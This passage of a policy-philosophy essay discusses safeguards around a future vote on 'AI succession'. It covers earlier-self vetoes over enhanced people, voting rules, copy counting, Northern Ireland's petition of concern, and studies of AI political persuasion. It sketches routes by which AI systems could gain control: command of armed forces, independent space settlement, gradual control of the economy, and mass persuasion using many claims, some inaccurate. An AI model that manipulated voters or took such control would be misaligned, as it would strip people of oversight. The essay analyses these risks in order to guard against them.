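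The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting Evaluatiewet Wvggz en Wzd*, which explains a draft reform, concedes that the law does not spell out the whole procedure, so doctors often apply for an ordinary court order to be safe. The reform would let doctors start the listed treatment as soon as the prosecutor files the request. Van Melle and colleagues favour a ruling within 24 hours, requested jointly by the psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts.

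A veto on a vote about AI succession would not need to work that quickly, but its trigger would need to be just as clear. An instruction to step in "if I stop being myself" would leave an enhanced woman's friends arguing over whether that had happened.

### What patients think of being bound

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK emailed to 20,134 people in late 2017. One question was whether doctors should respect a person's advance care plan even if the person no longer agrees with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77%) thought this a good idea, 120 (13%) were undecided and 90 (10%) were against it. The researchers could use the written reasons of 565 people, many of whom gave more than one:

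| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| Thinking during illness can be valid | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Directives are hard to write or apply | 14% | 97% | 51% |
| Directives threaten rights or self-respect | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |

One supporter had given staff permission to detain them when necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." An opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state, and thought psychiatrists were wrong to see it as purely destructive. Many enhanced people would probably say the same about their enhancements.

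The 77% may overstate support among patients generally. Fewer than 6% of the people who received the email completed a questionnaire, and the question began with the remark that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The respondents' reasons are more useful than the percentages, because many respondents had relevant experience. Of the 565, 62% had been in hospital for their illness and 34% had been detained there by law.

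### What enhancement lacks

When self-binding directives work, they do so because the patients know their illness. Supporters in the survey described a distinct change in their thinking that they had been through before and could recognise afterwards. Nobody has this experience with a new enhancement, so the first people to take it cannot list in advance which of their later opinions will be symptoms. They could, however, help later users make such a list.

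Patients also recover, so a man whose doctors treated him against his will can later thank them, or complain and rewrite his directive. One woman in the Dutch interviews had improved hers after each episode. An enhanced person may never return to the earlier state, in which case nobody learns whether the earlier self would have been grateful for the intervention. The closest equivalent to recovery is regularly switching off an implant. This safeguard cannot cover people whose genes were edited before birth.

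A society could supply the outside judge, but that judge would have a harder job than a Dutch one, who looks for a mental disorder and a risk of serious harm. An enhanced woman would pass any ordinary test of competence, perhaps more easily than the judge would. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) notes that Dutch law treats restoring a patient's autonomy as one purpose of compulsion, but forcing the enhanced woman back to a less capable state might reduce her autonomy. The judge would have to rely on the signs of corruption discussed earlier, such as broken promises and insensitivity to counterargument, which are much less clear than the signs of mania.

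### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked whether a changed person can cancel what an earlier self arranged. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes the start of his example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He asks her to promise that she never will, even if he begs her. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) gives the rest of the example. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard her husband as only "his corrupted later self", and she makes the promise. He later loses his ideals, inherits the land, and asks her to revoke the document. She believes that the man she made the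 promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had already argued that personal identity consists of physical and psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. When the connections are weak, a person's past commitments bind them less. This makes it hard to bind an enhanced self, because a treatment that changes a woman more gives her earlier self more to fear but also weakens that self's claim on her. The nobleman avoids the difficulty by binding his wife, who has not changed, and an earlier self's veto likewise needs an unenhanced custodian.

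The example is also persuasive because most readers prefer generosity to greed. Suppose instead that a young landowner had made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and that he later became generous. By the same reasoning, she would have to obey the younger man and keep the peasants poor, even though her promise is no evidence of which version of her husband is corrupted.

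### Whether earlier wishes should prevail

Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and painted much the same picture every day. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin, a legal philosopher, imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she became demented. He thought doctors should obey it. He argued that Margo could still enjoy experiences but could no longer form a view of what made her life as a whole good, so her earlier view still stood.

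Dresser, a legal scholar who had criticized psychiatric Ulysses contracts in the 1980s, replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them. She thought Margo's present interests should count for more than an earlier plan she could no longer understand.

Dworkin and Dresser disagree about Margo, but both their arguments favour the enhanced person. Dworkin held that an earlier decision remains in force because nobody capable of autonomy has replaced it since, and an enhanced woman is capable of replacing hers. Dresser's objection that people cannot foresee their later lives applies more strongly to an untried enhancement than to dementia. Neither argument would let an earlier self overrule a competent enhanced person about her own body or career. A veto on her vote for AI succession therefore needs a different defence, namely that the vote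 affects everyone else.

That defence makes the arrangement less like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The political theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), and at first thought a society could use a constitution to bind itself in the same way. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he doubted this, partly because the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had objected that people in politics try to bind only others. A majority that writes a constitution restrains its opponents and people not yet born. Similarly, people who never intend to be enhanced might vote for strict vetoes on enhanced people and call it collective self-restraint. A volunteer who signs her own directive does bind herself, but the directive should have no power over her grandchildren, who are not parties to it.

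### Forms a veto could take

The simplest form of veto is a written instruction. Before her treatment, the woman records which changes of mind she would accept, and asks an unenhanced friend to enforce the instruction. She might accept a later vote for succession if an unenhanced panel could follow her reasons, but reject one that came with a loss of interest in her children. This needs no new technology, but her friend can't ask her earlier self what she meant, and she will probably not have foreseen the situation in which her friend has to apply the instruction.

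If emulation becomes possible, she could leave a copy of her mind instead. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman of Forethought, describes how an institution could use such copies, or AI systems reset to their original state, to stay faithful to its founding values. Before each high-stakes decision, it would wake a copy whose values had not had time to drift and tell it only what it needed to know. The institution could also wake several copies, brief them in different ways, let some advise on how to brief the rest, and then have them all discuss the decision. Strong disagreement between a less-informed copy and a better-informed one would be a warning sign.

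Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an institution trying to keep its values fixed might, in an extreme case, forbid any reasoning that could change them, which would end progress in philosophy. A long reflection exists partly to make such progress, so it could not adopt that rule.

An unmodified version could also stay awake alongside the enhanced one, with the power to undo changes. The commenter under *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* who suggested this admitted that undoing a change might mean terminating the version that had it. The unmodified version would then be deciding whether someone lived. It would also have a conflict of interest if the two shared a house, a bank account or a spouse. Letting it suspend the enhanced version's vote instead would be safer.

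Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, suggested a still narrower power in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and considered letting a "last judge" veto the result, but not change it, before the AI acted on it. This limit stops the judge from becoming a ruler, but a veto is weak if the other side can keep trying. If a judge has a 90% chance of rejecting each bad proposal and the attempts are independent, the chance of approving at least one of ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Supporters of AI succession should therefore have to wait many years between attempts.

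### The briefing problem

Suppose a society stores a copy of a woman's mind in 2040 and wakes it in 2240 to ask whether her enhanced later self's support for AI succession is sound. The copy has never heard of the AI systems involved or the last two centuries of arguments. If she answers on her first day, her answer will mostly reflect her ignorance. If she studies for ten years with enhanced tutors, she may come to agree with them because they are right, because they chose what she read, or because she has no other friends.

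With some amount of briefing, an earlier self may know enough to judge succession without having been won over to it, but nobody can say in advance how much. Under van Fraassen's rule of trusting one's sound future opinions, she should also defer to her later self if she believes that self reasoned well. She therefore needs to find out how her later self reached its view, which takes less briefing than deciding about succession from scratch. She can check whether her later self still keeps promises and can still state the best case against succession.

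Briefing the copies differently gives some protection. Suppose the society wakes 12 copies of the woman. Supporters of succession brief four, opponents brief another four, and the last four do their own research in a library. If the supporters' four approve of the successor and the opponents' four object, the briefings have determined the answers and the result is worth little. If ten of the 12 object, they must include copies from all three groups, and the objection deserves attention, though it is still one person's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest using majority votes to correct random drift, but a vote cannot remove a fault that every copy started with.

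The society should also ask each copy for her opinion at several stages, perhaps after a day, a month and a year. If her view changes when she learns a fact that anyone can check, that fact is probably the reason, but the cause is harder to identify if her view changes gradually while she is living with her tutors' families. By the end of the year she is also a person with a life of her own, and the society owes her a place to live.

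### How often a veto would be right

Suppose that 20% of enhancements corrupt people. Earlier selves object to 90% of the corrupting ones. They also object to 50% of the sound ones, because even a good change can look alarming to someone who has not been through it. For 100 enhancements, the results are:

| | Vetoed | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound | 40 | 40 | 80 |
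| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

Only 18 of the 58 vetoes, about 31%, stop corruption. The other 40 block improvements. But the veto makes the remaining enhancements much safer, since only 2 of the 42 that go ahead (about 5%) are corrupting, compared with 20% if nobody had a veto.

The veto prevents 18 harms but also blocks 40 benefits, so it is worth having if a corrupting enhancement does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a sound one does good. It probably isn't worth having for a mild memory drug that people can stop taking, but it almost certainly is for a vote that could end human control of the future, especially if a veto only delays the vote.

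If earlier selves objected to all 20 corrupting enhancements, the share of correct vetoes would rise only to 33%. If they objected to 10% of the sound ones instead of 50%, it would rise to 69%. A society should therefore put most of its effort into reducing mistaken objections, which a second review could do. Suppose that reviewers who use different evidence uphold 90% of the objections to corrupting enhancements and 20% of the objections to sound ones. About 24 of the 100 enhancements would then stay blocked, and about 67% of those would be corrupting. The number of sound enhancements that went ahead would rise from 40 to 72, and the number of corrupting ones from 2 to about 4. That increase in corrupting enhancements may be acceptable for a reversible treatment, but it is harder to accept for people about to vote on AI succession.

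An earlier self also becomes less useful with time. After enough changes, she might object to 95% of enhancements, whether sound or corrupting. If 20 of 100 enhancements were corrupting, she would veto 19 of those and 76 of the 80 sound ones. Of the enhancements she vetoed, 20% would be corrupting, the same proportion as among all 100, so her objection would be no evidence that an enhancement was corrupting.

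### The dead hand

The error rate helps to explain why it is dangerous to let past views govern the present. In 1526 the bishop of London burned copies of William Tyndale's English translation of the New Testament. If Europeans alive that year had stored their minds and kept a veto over later changes in belief, most would probably have vetoed religious toleration, open atheism and votes for women. Many would have sincerely expected those changes to send people to hell.

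The people of 1526 might also have vetoed nuclear weapons, and many people today would be grateful. A better reply to the objection is that the damage depends on what the veto covers. If they could have forbidden only the replacement of humanity, they could not have prevented any of those reforms. But even this narrow veto, if it were permanent, would settle the question of AI succession by refusing it forever.

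Some objections from earlier selves would come only from attachment to what they were used to. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. One of its examples is a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose from the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

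Bostrom and Ord suspected that the same bias lay behind much of the opposition to enhancement. They proposed asking people who think raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Most will say no, and they then have to explain why the present level happens to be about the best possible. In a second version of the test, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, but a permanent therapy would exactly cancel the effect. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the chemical disappears, leaving everyone cleverer than before. Anyone who would leave people that way has reason to doubt their original objection to enhancement.

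A custodian could ask an earlier self such questions before accepting her veto. If she objects that an enhancement makes people more trusting, the custodian can ask whether she would like them to be less trusting. If the questions led earlier selves to withdraw half of their mistaken vetoes and none of the correct ones, the share of vetoes that stopped corruption would rise from 31% to 47%.

She may also have a good answer. A middling amount of trust could well be best, since very trusting people lose their savings and very suspicious people lose their friends. The test is harder to apply to AI succession, because succession does not raise or lower a trait. The nearest equivalent is to imagine that AI systems have run the world for centuries and that humans propose to take over from them permanently. Someone who would reject both this takeover and AI succession may simply favour whoever is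 already in charge. But they could also answer that both changes are irreversible, which is a sound reason for caution, or that they care about humanity in particular. The long reflection is supposed to decide, among other things, whether that second answer expresses a bias or a value.

### Scope, expiry and override

An earlier self's veto should cover the later self's binding vote on AI succession and perhaps her consent to further enhancements. It should not cover her job, her marriage or her freedom to argue for succession. If she votes for succession over her earlier self's objection, officials could record an abstention. They should not record a vote against, because that would let earlier selves go on voting indefinitely.

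Each veto should also affect only one person's vote. Suppose any one of 500 stored minds could stop AI succession for everyone, and each had a 1% chance of objecting for a bad reason. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would object for a bad reason, whatever the merits of the proposal. A society that wants a veto over the whole decision should give that veto to a group.

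Every Dutch directive has to state how long it remains valid, and an earlier self's veto should too. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults alive at any time would die within about 19 years, and concluded that laws and constitutions should lapse after that. A fixed term works less well for enhancement, because 19 years is a short wait for a corrupted person who expects to live for centuries. The veto could instead lapse after 20 years only if examiners found no signs of corruption. Once it lapsed, the custodian would still have the right to read out the earlier self's objection before the vote, and the enhanced person would have to answer it publicly.

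People also need a way to override a veto that is plainly mistaken. Under the Dutch rule, patients can cancel a directive once an expert certifies that they are competent, but nearly every enhanced person would pass that test. Instead, the unenhanced custodian and independent reviewers should both have to agree to an override, followed by a year's delay in which anyone can challenge their reasons.

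The custodian will come under pressure. The nobleman's wife, for example, has to live with the man whose request she refuses, and he may control the household's money. An enhanced person's custodian should therefore not be a spouse, an employee or anyone else who depends on them, and appointing several custodians would be safer. Even honest custodians would be powerless if enhanced voters could repeal the law that gives custodians their authority, so changing that law should require the separate consent of the unenhanced.

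## Dividing the final decision between enhanced and unenhanced people

If unenhanced people have the power to stop AI succession, they might overrule people who understand the question better. Anyone who writes the rules for the final decision therefore has to answer the claim that enhanced people should decide alone.

### The case for letting the wiser decide

Some answers about AI succession are presumably better than others, and a mistake could last forever. If enhancement has worked, enhanced people are more likely to find the better answer, so it seems reckless to let anyone else decide. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues similarly that voters' incompetence in ordinary elections justifies restricting who takes part, a system known as epistocracy. The argument for letting the enhanced decide applies whether they favor or oppose succession. If an unenhanced majority were about to approve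 succession and the enhanced had noticed a fatal flaw in the plan, most people would want the enhanced to be able to stop it.

One reply is that the wisdom of enhanced people is itself in dispute, whereas a pilot has shown her skill by earning a licence and making thousands of landings. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) surveys theories of authority to ask whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately govern, and several of them apply to enhanced people too. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They needn't understand its reasoning, but they must be able to check its record. Enhanced people could build a record in medicine or forecasting, but nobody can build one in deciding AI succession, because that decision happens only once. Good forecasts also wouldn't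 show that their values were sound. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by guardians on similar grounds, because guardians would need both great virtue and great knowledge, and no group has shown that it has both.

Enhanced people can fairly reply that unenhanced people haven't proved their wisdom either, and that all of them have the flaws on Wei Dai's list. But this means only that neither group has earned the right to decide alone. While this doubt remains, wrongly waiting is usually safer than wrongly approving succession, because a society that has refused succession can still approve it later.

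The enhanced may also have a personal stake in the decision. An emulation might expect to live comfortably among AI systems for thousands of years, while people with bodies could lose their income and influence. Courts bar judges from cases in which they stand to gain, but here the unenhanced have a stake too, since they keep their power if succession does not happen. Self-interest is therefore a reason to require both groups to agree rather than trust either one alone.

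Even undoubted expertise may not give someone a right to rule. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from one to the other the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but she can't order him to have it. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) bases democracy on treating people as equals in ways that they can recognise. Philip Pettit thinks that people are unfree under a ruler who could interfere with them at will, even if the ruler never does.

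Supporters of giving enhanced people more say could argue that a patient who refuses surgery mostly harms himself, whereas a mistaken decision about AI succession would harm every later generation. This is a serious point, and someone certain that the enhanced were right might reasonably care less about equal votes. Anyone less certain would still have to work out who is mistaken.

Hélène Landemore defends democracy on different grounds, arguing that groups whose members think in different ways reach better answers than even very able individuals. This would favour including the unenhanced, particularly if the enhanced had all taken the same treatment. But Rost points out that nobody knows whether diversity still helps when one participant's abilities differ in kind from everyone else's. More generally, Rost argues that theories of legitimate government assume that the people being ruled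 can follow the reasons their rulers give, or at least judge the results. That assumption still holds under mild enhancement, but radical enhancement could leave unenhanced voters deciding on reasons they cannot follow. A society that wants them to hold real power should therefore limit how far the two groups' abilities diverge before the final decision.

### Deciding without a majority

Enhanced people might make the final decision even if no one gives them the right to. They could do so by setting the agenda, supplying the arguments, running the institutions, increasing their numbers, or acting before the vote.

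Control of the agenda can be enough by itself. Suppose that 100 voters are considering three options and rank them as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Human control | Shared power | AI succession |
| 35 | Shared power | AI succession | Human control |
| 25 | AI succession | Human control | Shared power |

Of the 100 voters, 25 think that sharing power with AI would be worse than either human control or succession. If the chair first holds a vote between human control and shared power, human control wins by 65 to 35. Succession then beats human control by 60 to 40, even though 75 voters prefer shared power to succession. If the chair instead starts with shared power against succession, shared power wins and then loses to human control. A society could prevent the order of votes from leading to succession by requiring succession to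 beat every alternative in a separate vote. In this example, succession would lose to shared power, and the default would apply.

Enhanced people could also write most of what voters read about succession. The obvious rule is to give opponents equal space, equal money and help from critics as able as the supporters, but the experiments described below suggest that the speed and length of the arguments also need limits.

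Enhanced officials might draft the question, count the ballots and run the power stations. If they threatened to resign after an unwelcome result, others might give in. Teams of enhanced and unenhanced people should therefore run the vote, and unenhanced staff should be able to keep essential services going. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, recommend that societies build autonomous AI military and security forces only under the joint control of several groups. An army with enhanced officers also needs joint control.

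It may be hardest to stop one side from acting before the vote. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the Solar System's resources lie beyond Earth, and that a society with access to them could quickly grow so much larger than the others that they would be powerless. If supporters of succession had already sent AI systems to claim those resources, a vote on Earth against succession might change very little. The rules should list the acts that count as succession, such as giving AI systems command of armed forces or letting them settle space independently, and require the same consent for each as for the final decision. The list will have gaps, so a court with enhanced and unenhanced judges should be able to halt an unlisted act while it considers the case.

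### Counting copies

Ordinary democratic rules are enough to weight each group's support by its size. Suppose 10 out of 100 people are enhanced, and 70% of them favour succession, compared with 40% of the other 90. If each person has one vote, 7 + 36 = 43 people vote in favour, and succession falls short of a majority.

Now suppose that each enhanced person is an emulation that runs as ten copies, and that every copy votes as the original would. There are 190 voters, and

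(10 × 7 + 36) / (10 × 10 + 90) = 106 / 190 ≈ 56%.

Succession passes, although nobody has changed their mind. Five copies each would have been enough, giving 71 votes out of 140. If only supporters copied themselves, the seven of them would need four copies each. A single supporter could do it alone by running as 16 copies, for a majority of 58 to 57. Opponents could copy themselves in response, and the result would then depend on which side could afford more computers.

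Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of those minds. They offer their propositions tentatively and suggest parts of a voting system rather than a complete one.

A society could license the creation of each copy and limit the political power of copies made illegally. Bostrom and Shulman suggest such limits to reduce the incentive for illegal copying. They also hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A copy would therefore be entitled to protection from harm even without a full vote, and the law would need a strong practical reason to deny it one.

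A second method is to change how votes count. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, such as intellectual property and reputation. If copies also shared one vote, each of the ten would cast a tenth of a vote and support would return to 43%. This is fair to copies that separated last week, but after fifty years apart they may have different friends, beliefs and children, and a tenth of a vote each looks much more like disenfranchisement. A society could let copies gradually earn full votes in ordinary elections as their lives diverged. It would be safer to keep one vote per original person for the verdict, because supporters could make copies centuries in advance, giving them time to earn full votes.

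### Four decision rules

Without copying, the outcome depends on the decision rule and on how many people are enhanced. The table again assumes that 70% of enhanced people and 40% of unenhanced people favour succession.

| Rule | 10% of people enhanced | 60% enhanced | 90% enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, simple majority | 43%, fails | 58%, passes | 67%, passes |
| Equal votes, two-thirds majority | 43%, fails | 58%, fails | 67%, passes |
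| Enhanced people only advise | 40%, fails | 40%, fails | 40%, fails |
| Separate majorities in both groups | 70% and 40%, fails | 70% and 40%, fails | 70% and 40%, fails |

Equal votes are the easiest rule to defend to the public, but they stop protecting the unenhanced once a third of the population is enhanced. Requiring a two-thirds majority protects them until about 89% of the population is enhanced. It also makes succession harder to approve when enhanced and unenhanced people agree, which may be reasonable for an irreversible step.

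An advisory role for enhanced people keeps the decision in unenhanced hands, but it lets unenhanced people ignore a useful warning. Suppose that 60% of the unenhanced favoured succession and only 20% of the enhanced did, because the enhanced had found a flaw that others could not see. Succession would go ahead under the advisory rule, whereas a rule requiring separate majorities would stop it. An advisory role also denies a vote to everyone who has ever accepted an implant, which gives them more reason to try to influence the decision informally.

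Separate majorities therefore seem the best of the four, since either group can block the change and neither can impose it. But if only 1% of people remained unenhanced, half of them, or about one person in 200 overall, could stop everyone else. A group's veto can also block sound proposals, just as an earlier self's veto can. People must also decide who belongs to which group.

### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

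Northern Ireland has used a rule of this kind since 1998, when the Good Friday Agreement set up a government shared between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other. If 30 members sign a petition of concern, a simple majority is not enough to pass a proposal. According to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, the proposal then needs support from 60% of the whole chamber and 40% of each of the two communities. This is less strict than requiring a majority in both communities, but a community that votes together can still block almost any proposal.

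Members tabled seven petitions in the first Assembly, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 115 between 2011 and 2016. The Detail found that those 115 concerned only 31 bills and motions, and that members often petitioned against many amendments to the same bill. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) signed 86 of the 115 petitions. It was the only party with enough members to reach 30 signatures alone, and it tabled 82 without help.

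Few petitions of concern had much to do with protecting a community. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, and a DUP petition blocked it. The DUP also petitioned against 47 amendments to a welfare bill, and the nationalist parties, Sinn Féin and the SDLP, then used petitions to stop the welfare changes at the final stage. Petitions also spared three of the five members found guilty of misconduct after September 2012 from any penalty. Professor Jon Tonge told the British parliament that the DUP had plainly used the petition as a veto, most often on welfare (Hansard, *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2021).

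The Assembly kept passing laws despite the veto. The legal scholar Alex Schwartz noted in 2014 that it had passed 86 since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has no such veto.

The parties promised in 2020 to petition only as a last resort, and a 2022 law tightened the procedure. Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026) lists the main changes. The 30 members must now come from more than one party and confirm their petition after 14 days, and they cannot use one to protect a colleague from discipline. In January 2026, SDLP's *O’Toole* (2026) complained that the Assembly still had not adopted the standing orders needed to put the law fully into practice.

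Members still use the petition. Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports that a bill to plan staff training for Irish-language schools failed on 24 November 2026, although 43 of the 73 members present supported it. Schwartz thinks the claim of harm to unionists looks strained.

A long reflection should give the unenhanced a veto over AI succession and nothing else. They will still be tempted to argue that a tax or a school syllabus brings succession closer. Bosnia sends disputes over a community's "vital interest" to conciliation and then to its constitutional court, which requires proof of actual harm. A court could likewise decide whether a disputed measure is a step towards succession. It should not make the unenhanced prove that succession itself would harm them, because the vote is partly meant to decide that.

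Northern Ireland also shows how such rules can weaken people who fit neither category. The Alliance Party registers as "other", so its votes count towards the overall total but not towards the unionist or nationalist totals. Schwartz calculates that the cross-community rules reduce the party's absolute voting power, roughly its chance of deciding a vote, by about 41 percentage points. The loss has grown as Alliance has become the third-largest party. In 2001 some of its members registered as unionists so that the Assembly could elect David Trimble as First Minister.

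People with mild enhancements could end up in the same position, or could switch groups to change a result. One solution is to require a majority of the unenhanced and a majority of everyone. Mildly enhanced people would then count fully in the second majority, but strongly enhanced people would lose their veto if there were few of them. Whichever version a society adopts, it should define the groups by treatment records rather than self-identification, and do so before anyone knows how a vote will go.

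### Whether votes protect independent judgement

A separate vote protects unenhanced people only if they vote by their own judgement. Nobody can test whether they would do so when greatly enhanced people try to persuade them, but researchers have run large experiments on persuasion by AI.

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less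 than one point.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. The team checked 466,769 of the models' claims and estimated that combining every feature that increased persuasion would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with 29.7% of claims inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The inaccuracy probably arose because a model that produces many claims quickly also produces more false ones. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

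The following year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, and they could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

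AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, about 50 words every minute and a half. It then did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell an honest persuader from an inaccurate one. This is worrying for a vote on succession, because an emulation running at high speed would have the same advantage as an AI. It also suggests limiting how much either side can say to a voter at once. Fact-checking would still be worthwhile, but a fast persuader would keep most of its advantage.

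When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the shift due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation just before a vote could therefore matter much more than one a year earlier. If 40% of unenhanced people favoured succession, a 12.9-point shift would raise support to 52.9% and remove their veto, while a 1.9-point shift would raise it to only 41.9%. A society should hold the vote twice, at least a year apart, and require succession to pass both times. A second vote would help less if persuaders talked to voters every week.

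Persuaders can also win without changing people's opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked with AI models about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already sympathised. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

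A campaign could use the same approach to raise turnout, though voting takes more effort than signing a petition. Suppose that 43 of 100 people favour succession, 57 oppose it, and 60% of each side vote. Succession loses by 25.8 to 34.2. If AI raises turnout among supporters to 80%, succession wins by 34.4 to 34.2. Requiring approval from a majority of all eligible voters, not just of those who vote, would prevent this.

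These experiments probably overstate what would happen in a long reflection. The researchers paid people to take part, and a stranger presented one side of an issue that many had rarely considered. Opinions about well-known candidates moved less. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trial, support moved by nearly four points after about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Views on succession might be at least as firm after centuries of debate. But enhanced teachers and colleagues would have years to persuade people, rather than the few minutes available in these studies.

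Bostrom and Shulman would restrict people's exposure to extreme persuasion and let them use guardian AIs that evaluate other systems' arguments. Unenhanced voters may need such help, but whoever builds the guardian could then influence the decision. Voters should be able to choose among guardians from rival developers, including opponents of succession.

### One enhancement through every safeguard

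In a hypothetical society of ten million adults, four million favour succession. A company sells an implant that improves memory but also moves 20 in every 100 wearers from opposing succession to supporting it, so support among wearers rises from 40% to 60%. After thirty years, eight million people have the implant. To keep the sums simple, the same share of wearers supported succession beforehand as in the rest of the population, though this probably would not be true of real volunteers.

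Making the implant voluntary doesn't stop it from shifting opinion towards succession. A lottery among applicants needs only about 95 people in each group to detect a 20-point effect on support for succession, and the government publishes the result. People still buy the implant because their colleagues have better memories. Now 4.8 million wearers and 800,000 others favour succession, so it would win by 5.6 million to 4.4 million if everyone's vote counted equally.

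The two million unenhanced people serve as a reference population. Their support stays at 40%, which confirms that the difference is lasting. When researchers explain the wearers' arguments to some of them, support in that group rises to 46%. The arguments may therefore account for six points of the 20-point difference. Researchers can't tell from the survey whether corruption caused the other 14.

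Releasing the implant in small, reviewed steps might not have caught the problem earlier. Suppose the company had released it as ten upgrades, each raising support for succession by two percentage points. A trial with 1,560 people in each group would miss a shift of that size about four times in five. The reviewers would also have been wrong to treat support for succession as a fault in itself. They might instead have tested whether wearers keep promises and respond to counterarguments, found nothing unusual, and approved each upgrade.

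Reversibility has more effect. Every wearer spends a month with the implant off, and one million of the 1.6 million who changed their minds go back to opposing succession. Officials record these one million votes as abstentions because the voters give different answers with the implant on and off. Succession still wins, by 4.6 million to 4.4 million. If the company had sold an irreversible treatment, this safeguard would have removed no votes.

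Of the 600,000 who still support succession with the implant off, half had left instructions that let a custodian veto their vote. With those people abstaining, succession loses 4.3 million to 4.4 million. But under the rule proposed earlier, these vetoes lapse after 20 years if examiners find no sign of corruption. If nothing else changes, the enhanced can then win 4.6 million to 4.4 million just by waiting. Wearers who grew up with the implant may also have no earlier opinion for a custodian to defend.

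Requiring a majority of all ten million adults would close that gap, since 4.6 million is not enough. Requiring separate majorities of wearers and unenhanced people would be a stronger safeguard. Only 800,000 of the two million unenhanced people favour succession, so it would fail even if every wearer supported it and ran as ten copies. If the wearers are right, this safeguard lets the other 1.2 million unenhanced people hold back a change that would benefit everyone, though they might be persuaded in time.

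The enhanced could still win in several ways. They could persuade just over 200,000 unenhanced opponents, a shift of about ten points, which is smaller than the shift AI achieved with one conversation. A second vote would guard against this only if the effect faded between the votes. The enhanced could also reclassify wearers of the earliest upgrades as unenhanced. If those wearers favoured succession at the same 60% rate, moving slightly more than two million of them would produce a majority for succession in the unenhanced group. Or the enhanced could give AI systems control of the economy one contract at a time and delay the vote until it no longer mattered.

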